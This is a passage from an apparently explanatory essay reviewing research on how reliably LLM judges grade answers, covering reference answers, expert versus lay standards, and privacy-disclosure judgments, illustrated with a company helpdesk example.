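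The judges also passed wrong answers more often when they had written them, especially if they had no reference answer or only one of their own. If a helpdesk uses one model both to answer and to grade, and the model misreads DSR as the replacement form when answering, it will probably make the same mistake when grading.

The best models are now far ahead of all five judges and would answer many more of the finance questions, so fewer questions would fall in the table's "missed" columns. This doesn't show that a judge grades well on the questions it still misses, which will include many about a company's own forms and product codes.

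### Why missing facts lead to false accepts

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, July 2026), a study covering three languages, found that judges without a reference answer tended to accept incorrect answers. The study first tested each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether and where a reference answer appeared in the prompt. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings. This was the extreme result and doesn't indicate the typical effect, but comparison with human annotations showed that the changes generally improved the verdicts. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them, and the share of verdicts that change gives some idea of how much the judge had been guessing.

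Judges are probably generous in part because a wrong answer from a modern language model usually reads as well as a right one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate single responses to a sample of 5,000 prompts. The ratings varied when the same judge repeated the task, and they clustered near the top of the scale. The researchers' explanation is that most responses seem strong in isolation.

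Missing knowledge is only part of the problem, because judges also accept errors that they could have found in the prompt. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the incorrect ones, even though they could have found the programs' faults by working through the code. A judge that already tends to accept what it reads will be even more likely to do so when it has nothing to check the answer against.

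Newer judges mostly show the same tendency. In July 2026, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* compared five judges with subject experts on 302 answers, using a rubric made up mostly of penalties for errors. All but GPT-5.4 were more lenient than the experts on average. Grok 4.3's scores averaged only 2 percentage points above the experts' because its overly high and overly low scores largely cancelled out. Its individual scores were typically 13 points away from the experts', the largest error of the five.

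Judges seem to do better when the fault is visible in the text. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested judges on safety evaluation without reference answers. They found the judges unreliable at identifying problems in financial advice and more reliable on overt harms such as violence. Bad financial advice can be harder to recognise than a threat because it may contain no suspicious words.

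Giving the judge the missing facts as background text also helps, though less than giving it the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared the two on the same 500 pairs. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage came from the test's design, because correct answers repeated the reference and the judge only had to notice the match. Matching is less useful for an employee's question about laptops, which will rarely have just one correct wording.

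### What a reference leaves open

A reference gives only one acceptable answer, and it can't show whether something the graded answer adds is true. In a separate test on 310 summaries, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found signs that showing the judge a good summary led it to object to correct sentences in a different one. The effect was weak and statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. It is still plausible, because a sentence can be true and worth including even if the reference summary omits it.

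The risk of false rejects is clearer in question answering. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that comparing 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. The paper also examines 26 answers that reference-based labels marked as incorrect but human annotators judged to be factually correct. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may only mean that the reference is incomplete.

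Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, found a similar pattern in South Korean fire-safety law, where ordinary words often have special meanings. A "windowless floor" may have windows, because the term covers any storey above ground whose qualifying openings total no more than one-thirtieth of its floor area. A different decree defines how to measure floor area. The researchers collected 876 questions that the National Fire Agency had answered on a public petition portal. A GPT-4o judge then marked answers as right or wrong, using the agency's official answers as the reference.

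To check the judge, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers themselves. They were not legal specialists, but they had the official answers and the relevant law in front of them, and they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. The judge matched the human verdict on 88.3% of all the answers, rejected another 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which the humans rejected. It therefore rejected 15% of the answers the humans accepted. Its kappa with the humans works out to about 0.74. Nearly all its errors were on the strict side, even though GPT-4o was grading its own answers and might have been expected to be too lenient.

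Many of the false rejects came from questions where the official answer was brief and the graded answer gave more specific details. The judge treated the official answer as complete and marked the graded answer down for the extra details. In other cases, it rejected an answer that was consistent with the facts for not being specific enough. The prompt's criterion was whether the answer was "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official one, so some of these verdicts may reflect a stricter standard rather than a gap in the judge's knowledge. The rare false accepts were often generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

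A judge with a reference can also be too lenient. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro compare the answers with the official key. Six medical experts marked a sample with the same key. After the researchers removed unusable questions and the labels of one expert who differed sharply from the rest, 743 answers remained. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.649, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.921. This comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the second figure comes from a small set of control items and excludes that expert.

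The judge accepted 270 of the answers and the experts accepted 220. These totals and the kappa imply that the judge wrongly accepted roughly 83 answers and wrongly rejected roughly 33. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found six recurring patterns, three of which concern terminology. Some answers used medical terms that do not exist, including hybrids of Polish with English or Latin, some used real terms in the wrong sense, and some misspelt them. The other three patterns were errors in unnecessary extra material, answers to a different but valid reading of the question, and answers with less detail than the answer key.

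Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judge relied more on surface overlap with the reference, while the experts paid more attention to clinically or linguistically important errors. An answer that repeats the reference's wording and then adds an invented term will still overlap heavily with the reference. The judge in *TermJudge* also tended to accept invented terms. Even when a reference contains the right term, nobody can list in advance every wrong term a model might produce.

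### Grounded answers and correct answers

The closest case to the laptop example is a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, a study from MacEwan University in Canada, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built it for their own scheduling app and wrote its rules and procedures themselves. The knowledge base had only ten passages, and GPT-5.4, the judge, is unlikely to have been trained on them. The judge and three human raters scored answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 on groundedness (whether the knowledge base supports the answer) and correctness. The judge also received the retrieved passages and three scored examples.

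For the version of the chatbot in use, the judge's weighted kappa with the raters was 0.400 on groundedness and only 0.144 on correctness. Groundedness is easier to check from the prompt because the judge can compare the answer with the passages. Those passages may not show whether the answer is correct, particularly if the search missed the relevant rule. The raters also agreed with each other less on correctness (an alpha of 0.69, against 0.89 for groundedness), so some of the difference comes from the criterion itself. The judge again gave higher scores than the raters, averaging 1.44 on correctness to their 1.24.

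However, the order reversed when the researchers tested the chatbot with a full-precision model, where kappa was 0.389 on groundedness and 0.463 on correctness. The version in use ran a compressed copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to save money. The two versions also ran on different services and partly different software, so the cause is uncertain, and 43 questions are too few to settle it. Farinas and colleagues suggest that the judge agrees with people more when the answers are better. The raters' average correctness score rose from 1.24 to 1.43 with the full-precision model, while the judge's scores rose much less. A university that compared the two versions using only the judge would have underestimated how much worse the cheaper one was.

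### Short answers about local facts

Reference answers can also work very well when a judge doesn't know the facts itself. For *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl et al., 2025), native speakers wrote questions about things that are common knowledge in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but little known elsewhere. Human annotators judged that Llama 3.3 70B answered between 46% and 59% of the text questions correctly, depending on the country and language. When the same model judged answers with a reference, its verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.79. It wrongly accepted about 5% of the answers and wrongly rejected about 4%. The kappa between the model and the humans is roughly 0.8, not far below the average of 0.87 between two human annotators on the text questions.

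The judge did equally well on questions about photographs, with a correlation of 0.81, although it is a text-only model and could not see them. If the question asks for the name of the singer in the picture and the reference answer is Karel Kryl, a judge can reject any other name without seeing the picture. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had similarly reported that older models, when given a reference, could accurately grade answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

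These results look much better than those from the Polish exams, and the type of answer probably explains most of the difference. The reference answers in *CUS-QA* are mostly short noun phrases, averaging 20 to 30 characters, and many name a person or place. Even chrF, which only counts overlapping strings of characters, correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59. The human standard was also lenient, since an answer could pass despite minor invented details. When Libovický and colleagues counted an answer as good only if everything in it was also true, relevant and coherent, the judge's correlation on the text questions fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

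The judge still made some errors that nobody could explain. It repeatedly misgraded answers to questions about the singer Karel Gott, the football club Baník Ostrava and the Estates Theatre in Prague, whichever model had written the answers, and the researchers found nothing that these questions had in common.

Some helpdesk questions, such as "Which form do I need for a new laptop?", resemble those in *CUS-QA*. The answer is short, and a reference that names the form should be enough to grade it. "How do I get a new laptop while my manager is away?" is closer to the questions about fire-safety law because its answer has several steps, conditions and possible exceptions.

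### When the reference is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the reference is correct. MT-Bench supplies references written by GPT-4 for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and its standard procedure shows them to the judge. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed these references and found that 15 either gave a wrong answer or reached the right one through invalid reasoning. They corrected all 15 before running their own experiments.

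To test the effect of faulty references, human editors changed correct references so that the final answer was wrong but the style stayed the same. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa with the experts was 0.69 with correct human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the faulty ones. A reference taken from an unrelated question gave 0.50, so a plausible error did far more damage than irrelevant text. Most of the damage came from judges rejecting correct answers that differed from the faulty reference. Occasionally, a judge identified the reference as wrong and graded the answer correctly.

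Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61, within the margin of error of the human references. An expert can therefore save time by checking a model's drafts, but has to actually verify the answers, because an unchecked draft on a difficult question may be the kind of plausible error that misled the judges.

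Experts also make mistakes in reference answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty members and graduate researchers. In three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams, the auditors examined 152 cases in which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They traced 148 to flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading, and four to the model. Many of the grading faults came from rule-based programs, not LLM judges. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

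The clearest evidence about references comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory. Ansari and colleagues audited the benchmark, repairing 29 questions and dropping one. They kept the same LLM judge and changed only the questions and references, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A developer who saw only the first score would have blamed the model for faults in the test. The 152 cases from the other benchmarks show only false rejects, because auditors who examine failed answers cannot find wrong answers that passed by matching a wrong reference.

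Chandra and colleagues decided against using an LLM judge for their 50 physics problems because they considered it an extra source of error. Instead, they rewrote the problems so that almost every answer was a number that a program could compare with the solution. Even so, two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, and the researchers had to widen the answer key to accept answers based on more than one convention. With the widened key, GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50.

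A strong model's disagreement with a reference on a public subject such as physics is a good reason to check the reference. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* instructs the judge to grade mainly from its own knowledge, which should limit the harm from bad references but also lead the judge to overrule some good ones.

The same instruction would be risky for in-house terms. A judge that reads DSR as "data subject request" would object to a correct reference as readily as to a wrong one, so its objection is very little help in telling them apart. Only someone at the company can tell, and a reference that was right when they checked it can become wrong later. Chae and colleagues had to deal with outdated information in public law. A 2022 reform split South Korea's fire-safety code in two, but search engines still ranked pages about the old code highest,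 and models trained on earlier text often cited obsolete standards. Even less is published about changes inside a company. If the IT department replaces the DSR with a new form, every reference answer that names the old one becomes wrong the same day, and a judge that follows those references will reject the helpdesk's updated answers.

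## Whose judgment counts: experts, lay readers and the judge

A judge with the company's current glossary in its prompt can correctly interpret "DSR" as "desk-side repair" and still disagree with the IT department about what makes a good helpdesk answer. For example, an employee whose laptop screen has cracked might get two correct answers. One reads "File a DSR and keep the laptop at your desk." The other explains what a desk-side repair is, goes through every field on the form and describes what the technician will do. The judge might rate the longer answer higher because it is thorough, while the IT reviewer prefers the shorter one because employees with a cracked screen want the name of the form and tend to stop reading after two lines.

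Giving a judge the correct fact should change its verdict if the verdict rests on a factual error, but it won't if the judge is applying a different standard. In that case, somebody has to tell the judge what the profession values. Verdicts often involve both problems. Suppose a dietitian rejects an answer that recommends a ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates, to someone with diabetes, and the judge accepts it. The judge may lack information about a danger, or it may treat the danger as less serious than the dietitian does. Asking the judge separately whether the diet is dangerous would help to show which.

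### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's preferences as a judge with those of health professionals. They wrote 25 prompts on dietetics and 25 on mental health, covering topics such as food allergies, anxiety and autism, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians (averaging 9.6 years of experience) and ten clinical psychologists (averaging 15.2) compared the two answers to every prompt in their own field. For each pair, they chose the better answer overall and on two particular aspects, such as accuracy or clarity, and briefly explained each choice. GPT-4 answered the same questions.

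On the overall choice, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. The researchers also tried an expert persona, telling GPT-4 that it was a dietitian or a clinical psychologist. The table gives the percentage agreement between GPT-4 and the experts.

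| Question | Dietetics, plain prompt | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health, plain prompt | Mental health, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

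These figures rest on very few questions. The overall percentages are all multiples of four, as we would expect if each of the 25 pairs counted once, comparing the experts' joint preference with the judge's. If so, the persona's improvement amounts to one pair in each field. The 50 aspect questions in each field were spread over five categories, about ten in each, so the fall in agreement on clarity from 70% to 40% probably represents three questions.

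The gap between GPT-4 and the experts may still be wider than it looks. If 75% is how often any two dietitians agreed, a single dietitian would have matched the majority view on between 75% and 85% of the pairs. If the researchers compared GPT-4 with the majority, its 64% should be compared with that higher range.

### What the experts and the judge wrote

The written reasons show disagreements over both facts and standards. One dietitian called an answer misleading because carbohydrates alone do not necessarily raise the risk it described. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of non-specific symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. Its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers and note how well the answers followed the prompt.

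The dietitian's objection is about a fact, and a judge with better knowledge of nutrition might have raised it too. The psychologist's objection is mostly about professional conduct. Even if the suggested diagnosis were right, a clinician should not have offered it on so little evidence.

The experts and GPT-4 judged clarity differently. The experts wanted short answers in plain words, without jargon or complicated medical terms, that clients with any level of education could follow. One psychologist praised an answer for being brief because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry over the extra information. GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as clearer. The study's own categories also mix clarity with detail, since one of its clarity questions asks which response is "more comprehensive".

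However, the experts sometimes wanted more detail. A dietitian preferred an answer that explained why each food was good for a client with high cholesterol, because the client could then make his own choices. Another dietitian preferred an answer partly because it said "milk" instead of "dairy", which the dietitian considered less accurate. A general instruction to avoid jargon would not capture this preference, because both words are plain and only someone who knows the field would care which one the answer used.

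GPT-4's stated reasons are weaker evidence than the experts'. The software recorded GPT-4's choice before asking it for a two- or three-sentence explanation, and a model will justify a choice when asked, whether or not the justification describes what produced the choice. Like the experts, GPT-4 generally favoured answers that told the reader to consult a professional, and it sometimes favoured an encouraging tone.

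### What an expert persona changes

Telling a judge that it is a psychologist gives it no new facts about psychology. The instruction can only change which parts of its training it uses and which qualities it rewards. So if lack of knowledge caused most of the disagreement, a persona should have little effect on it, and this was the case overall.

The largest change was in the wrong direction. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the persona led GPT-4 to favour more technical answers with a larger vocabulary, while the psychologists worried that clients would misunderstand these answers or use them to diagnose themselves. Three questions are too few to establish this, but the explanation is plausible. Psychologists write much of their published work for each other, so a model told to act like one may favour the language used there, even though the psychologists in the study were assessing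 advice for the public.

The persona was a single sentence that specified a profession but not a reader. The rest of the prompt called for the best answer "from a human perspective" and described a leaderboard of "human-preferred answers", so GPT-4 had two accounts of whose preferences to follow. An instruction to act as a clinical psychologist checking advice for a patient with no medical training would have removed some of the ambiguity, but the study did not include one.

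The same problem would arise at the helpdesk. A judge told to act as an experienced IT technician might reward an answer full of internal abbreviations, because technicians write that way to each other. The real technician reviewing the answer knows that a new employee in sales has to understand it.

### Do judges have lay preferences?

In a follow-up, Szymanski and colleagues recruited ten lay readers per field through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them which answer in each pair was better overall. GPT-4 agreed with the lay readers 80% of the time in both fields, well above its agreement with the experts. Giving GPT-4 the expert persona lowered its agreement with the lay readers to 76%.

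The researchers' explanation is that models learn lay preferences in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fine-tune a model on human ratings of its answers, and most of the raters are not specialists in the subject. A judge built on such a model would tend to score answers the way those raters would.

The statistical evidence for the difference is weaker than the reported p-value of below 0.0001 suggests. The judge seems to have agreed with lay readers on 20 of 25 pairs, with dietitians on 16 and with psychologists on 15, and counts that small cannot produce such a low p-value. The test presumably counted each person's rating separately, but ten people's ratings of the same pair are not ten independent tests of the judge. The higher agreement with lay readers in both fields is more persuasive evidence.

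Even if the difference is real, it could have other causes. GPT-4 and the lay readers may both have missed the dangerous advice that the dietitians caught, and so chosen between the answers on qualities they could see, such as detail and organisation. They would then agree because they lacked the same knowledge, even if neither had learned from the other. In that case, a later model that knew more about nutrition would agree more with the dietitians, even if its developer kept using lay raters. This explanation could be tested by giving both GPT-4 and the lay readers a list of the errors in each answer. If it is right, both should move towards the dietitians' judgments.

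GPT-4 may also have agreed more with lay readers because its prompt asked for the answer that humans would prefer, and most humans are not dietitians. Another possibility is that lay readers agreed with each other more than the experts did, which would make their joint preference easier to match, but the study gives no figure for this.

The experts wanted plain, short answers for the sake of clients, but the lay readers, several of whom had used such services themselves, agreed more often with a judge that favored detail. The experts could still be right, because people may prefer an answer that they go on to misunderstand. The lay readers also gave only an overall choice, so they may have liked something other than the detail. It would be more informative to check what readers understood and did after reading each answer than to ask either group which answer it preferred.

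If language-model judges had learned the preferences of lay people in general, they should agree with lay people elsewhere. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) asked 23 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam in India to evaluate chatbot answers to 810 health questions written by people from the same communities. One writer with dengue fever asked whether eating papaya leaves would help, and another asked how to control diabetes without tablets. The raters marked clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness as "yes", "somewhat" or "no". They judged accuracy from general knowledge, since the study deliberately relied on ordinary users.

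The two judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, each correlated with the human raters at only about 0.13, but with each other at 0.40. Agreement with the raters was weakest on helpfulness, where GPT-4o's correlation was 0.09 and Sarvam-M's was indistinguishable from zero. In pairwise comparisons, the human raters favoured the model Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M.

The correlation is low partly because the judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the human scores varied about four times as much relative to their average. Scores that barely vary cannot closely follow another set. The judges and the raters still ranked the three models in broadly the same order by average score, with Qwen3 first and Llama 3.1 last.

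This study is evidence against the idea that judges reflect lay preferences everywhere. It is weaker evidence on whether they reflect the preferences of the people who rated answers during training, since few of them are likely to have been Malayalam speakers with questions about local remedies. GPT-4o may also have been worse at judging fluency in these languages, which would be a lack of knowledge rather than a different taste.

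The human raters in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* were three senior law students, who stand between lay readers and experts. They had extensive training in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and worked under an expert's supervision. They and three newer model judges rated GPT-5.4's reasoning in freedom of expression cases, using the Court's own judgment for comparison. As in the Indian study, the model judges agreed with each other more than with people. Krippendorff's alpha for how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was came to 0.41 among the model judges and 0.09 among the students.

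The students' low figure partly reflects how similar their marks were. Nearly all were at the top of the five-point scale, and 87% were within one point of each other, so the marks varied too little to show much agreement beyond chance. The three judges broadly agreed on how complete the legal reasoning was, but their agreement on conciseness was only 0.08. On that criterion, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.44 points above the students, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.54 points below them.

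One difference was over which step of the legal test GPT-5.4 handled worst. The students found its answers weakest on the last step, which asks whether a restriction on free expression was necessary in a democratic society. For answers produced with two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest marks to the step before it, which asks whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. In a case about photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner, GPT-5.4 missed a practical point the Court had accepted, that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. One version of its answer said only that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the restriction was unlawful. A general reader might take this for proper caution, but the study criticises the answer for not deciding whether the restriction was lawful, as a court must.

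Lay feedback in training probably explains some of the disagreement with experts, but it does not easily explain why two judges resemble each other much more than they resemble lay people in India. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and some learn from other models' output, which could give them shared habits that don't come from human raters. None of these studies changed the training feedback while keeping everything else the same, so how much lay ratings contribute is still a guess.

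### When the experts disagree with each other

Whether medical experts share a standard depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies and grouped their results by the kind of work being graded. Agreement between language-model judges and people was highest, at 0.82 to 0.93, for structured documentation such as clinical notes. It was 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

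These ranges combine different statistics, so they show only a trend. Some studies of diagnosis also reached 0.90, far above the range for complex reasoning. The trend makes sense if documentation leaves professionals less room for reasonable disagreement. Whether a summary includes the patient's allergies is mostly a factual question, while the best next step for a patient with several illnesses depends on how a doctor weighs the risks.

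On complex medical tasks, physicians agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with model judges. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite HealthBench, a large test of medical answers that involved 262 physicians. Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to each kind of verdict, and agreement among physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. In MedHELM, another medical test, agreement between a panel of model judges and clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The panel had an advantage because several models' combined scores are steadier than one person's.

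The review concludes that legitimate disagreement among medical experts limits how well any judge can do. That is probably right, but a judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other doesn't necessarily share their standards. Two physicians may disagree about close calls while the judge disagrees with both of them about something they consider obvious, and the average agreement could still be the same. Li, Akhtar and colleagues also warn that when a judge shares a gap in knowledge with the system it is grading, agreement will look good unless a reviewer without that gap checks the affected answers. GPT models acted as judges in 36 of the 49 studies. Thirteen studies used no human experts to check the judge, and the rest used a median of three, so "the experts" may mean three colleagues with similar training.

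*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows in more detail why experts disagree about research proposals. Ten researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, their preferences between proposals matched only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. They then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

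Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement in transcripts of these discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Better information or a second reading could settle all these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about things nobody knew yet, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Only 21% clearly came from different standards, where researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success. The rest came from unclear prompts or other causes.

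If doctors are similar, some of the low agreement on complex medical tasks also comes from haste and misreading rather than legitimate disagreement. More careful reviewers would then agree with each other more, and a judge that only matched the careless reviewers would do worse than the careful ones. In the *TASTE* study, the researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

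Discussion alone did not raise agreement with researchers outside the pair, which was 49% across all judgments afterwards, slightly lower than before. It rose to 68% only for judgments that a researcher had discussed and was strongly confident about. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals from these judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

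Even on these clearer cases, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 60% of the pairs, narrowly above chance. The other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers' judgments.

Fable 5's errors seem to come more from applying a different standard than from a lack of knowledge. It chose the researchers' favourite in 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals responded to different prompts. Its overall rate was 60%, so it must have chosen their favourite in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals responded to the same prompt. Random guessing would have got about half of those right. The lower score suggests that Fable 5 consistently favoured something the researchers did not value, although 18 pairs are few and some of them share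 a proposal.

Baig and colleagues suggest that the language-model judges may have disagreed with the researchers because the judges considered how well each proposal answered its prompt. The rubric told both groups not to focus on this, because they were assessing the quality of the research. The prompt still appeared to drive 42% of the judges' choices when both proposals shared a prompt, compared with 5% when they did not. Removing the prompt from the judges' instructions raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so the models may learn to reward the most direct answer even without any influence from lay raters.

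Giving the judges a written rubric helped, but it did not ensure that they applied it. Without the rubric, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time. Adding examples of the researchers' own preferences improved some judges and made others worse. According to their written justifications, the judges often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, then used those preferences as a shortcut. In law, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* describes work by Chlapanis and colleagues on Greek bar exams, in which judges matched experts only when they had detailed rubrics tied to particular passages of model answers.

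A judge's strictness seems easier to change than its priorities. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared judges' ratings of the soundness of research proposals with experts' ratings. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified all of the proposals that the experts considered sound but only 5% of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 56% of the unsound proposals but only 74% of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently. The result is still a reason to be careful with claims that a judge is inherently lenient, because leniency can depend on the prompt.

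All of these studies treat agreement with people as the goal, which makes sense only if the people are right. Baig and colleagues mention other work that measures research judgment by citations or by the results of experiments. Agreeing with experts and predicting results are different abilities, so a model could plausibly do one but not the other. A helpdesk can check results for some of its own questions. If employees who received the short answer filed the right form more often than those who received the long one, that is better evidence than the technician's or the judge's preference. No such result would settle whether a colleague should have learned about Tom Hale's medical leave, and people often disagree about that too.

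## Judging whether private information was rightly disclosed

Suppose the helpdesk assistant can also search the company's staff records. A payroll officer asks for Priya Nair's bank details because her salary payment has bounced, and the assistant replies with the account number. A curious colleague then asks the same question and gets the same reply. Payroll needed the number and the colleague should not have received it, but a judge that receives only the answer will give both replies the same verdict, so it has to be wrong about one of them.

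Most researchers who study such cases start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that information may be shared as long as the sharing fits the norms of the setting, so protecting privacy is different from keeping information secret. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five elements of any instance of sharing: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, which the theory calls the transmission principle.

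In the bank example, the person, the sender and the type of information are the same both times. The recipient changes, and so do the terms, because payroll receives account numbers to pay people. The terms alone can decide a case. If the payroll officer wanted the number for a private dispute with Nair, sending it would be wrong even though the recipient was the same.

Researchers have asked judges four questions about private information: how sensitive a text is, whether an answer revealed a particular secret, whether a reader could infer the secret, and whether sharing it was appropriate. Nair's account number is highly sensitive whoever reads it, and both replies revealed it outright, so only the question about appropriateness distinguishes disclosure to the payroll officer from disclosure to the colleague. Judges also do much better on some of these questions than on others, so a claim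 that a model can "evaluate privacy" means little unless it specifies the question.

### How sensitive a text is

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) asked people and models to rate how private a text is, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts came from ten public collections, including emails from the energy company Enron, medical questions, anonymous confessions, reviews and tweets. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 rated every text five times, and 677 people from 45 countries rated 20 texts each. Both groups used the same written description of the scale.

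Participants often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 across all of them. The study also reports an average of 0.54 between pairs of participants, but that figure is less reliable because two people who each rate 20 of 250 texts have fewer than two texts in common on average.

The models agreed very strongly with the average human rating of each text, but they agreed with individual participants only about as well as the participants agreed with each other. Much of this difference arises because an average of about 55 ratings varies less than one person's rating. The result is still somewhat reassuring for a company that wants its judge to reflect typical opinion, though the employee whose details were disclosed may not share that opinion.

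Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models tend to overrate sensitivity, since the thirteen models' ratings averaged 2.6 and people's averaged 2.4. The four smallest models, which have one to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), account for the difference. Their averages ranged from 2.9 to 3.6, while the other nine models averaged about 2.3. One of the four, Llama 3.2 1B, gave tweets an average of 3.2, twice the human figure, and rated medical questions only slightly higher.

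The gap was more widespread for posts from a mental-health forum. People rated these 3.2 on average, and twelve of the thirteen models rated them higher, with Claude 3.5 Haiku at 4.5. The participants' comments suggest a reason. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless," while others judged by the topic or by how embarrassed the writer would be. The models nearly always considered both the topic and the risk of identification. An anonymous account of depression could therefore get a 1 from one careful reader and a 5 from another. The scale permits either score because its descriptions mention identifiers and sensitive information but don't specify which matters more. Rating identifiability and sensitivity on separate scales would probably have produced better agreement.

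Models are good at noticing that a text contains something sensitive. In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave five models 161 chat excerpts that contained a secret and 161 that did not. No model missed more than one secret or raised more than 16 false alarms. The excerpts without secrets were ordinary chats picked at random, so the test was fairly easy. A helpdesk could use such a judge to select answers for closer checking, but it couldn't rely on the score to decide whether a disclosure was wrong, because Nair's account number would rate a 5 even when it was properly sent to payroll.

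### Whether an answer revealed a particular secret

Checking for one secret is simpler, because the judge knows what to look for. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated communities whose members have messages, purchase histories and secrets, and listed who was entitled to know each secret. An assistant with access to one member's files then talks to someone who tries to get it to reveal a secret. Three judge models (GLM-4-32B, Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo) receive the secret, the rules on who may know it, the conversation and the assistant's reply. They decide by majority vote whether the secret leaked, counting only complete and explicit disclosures.

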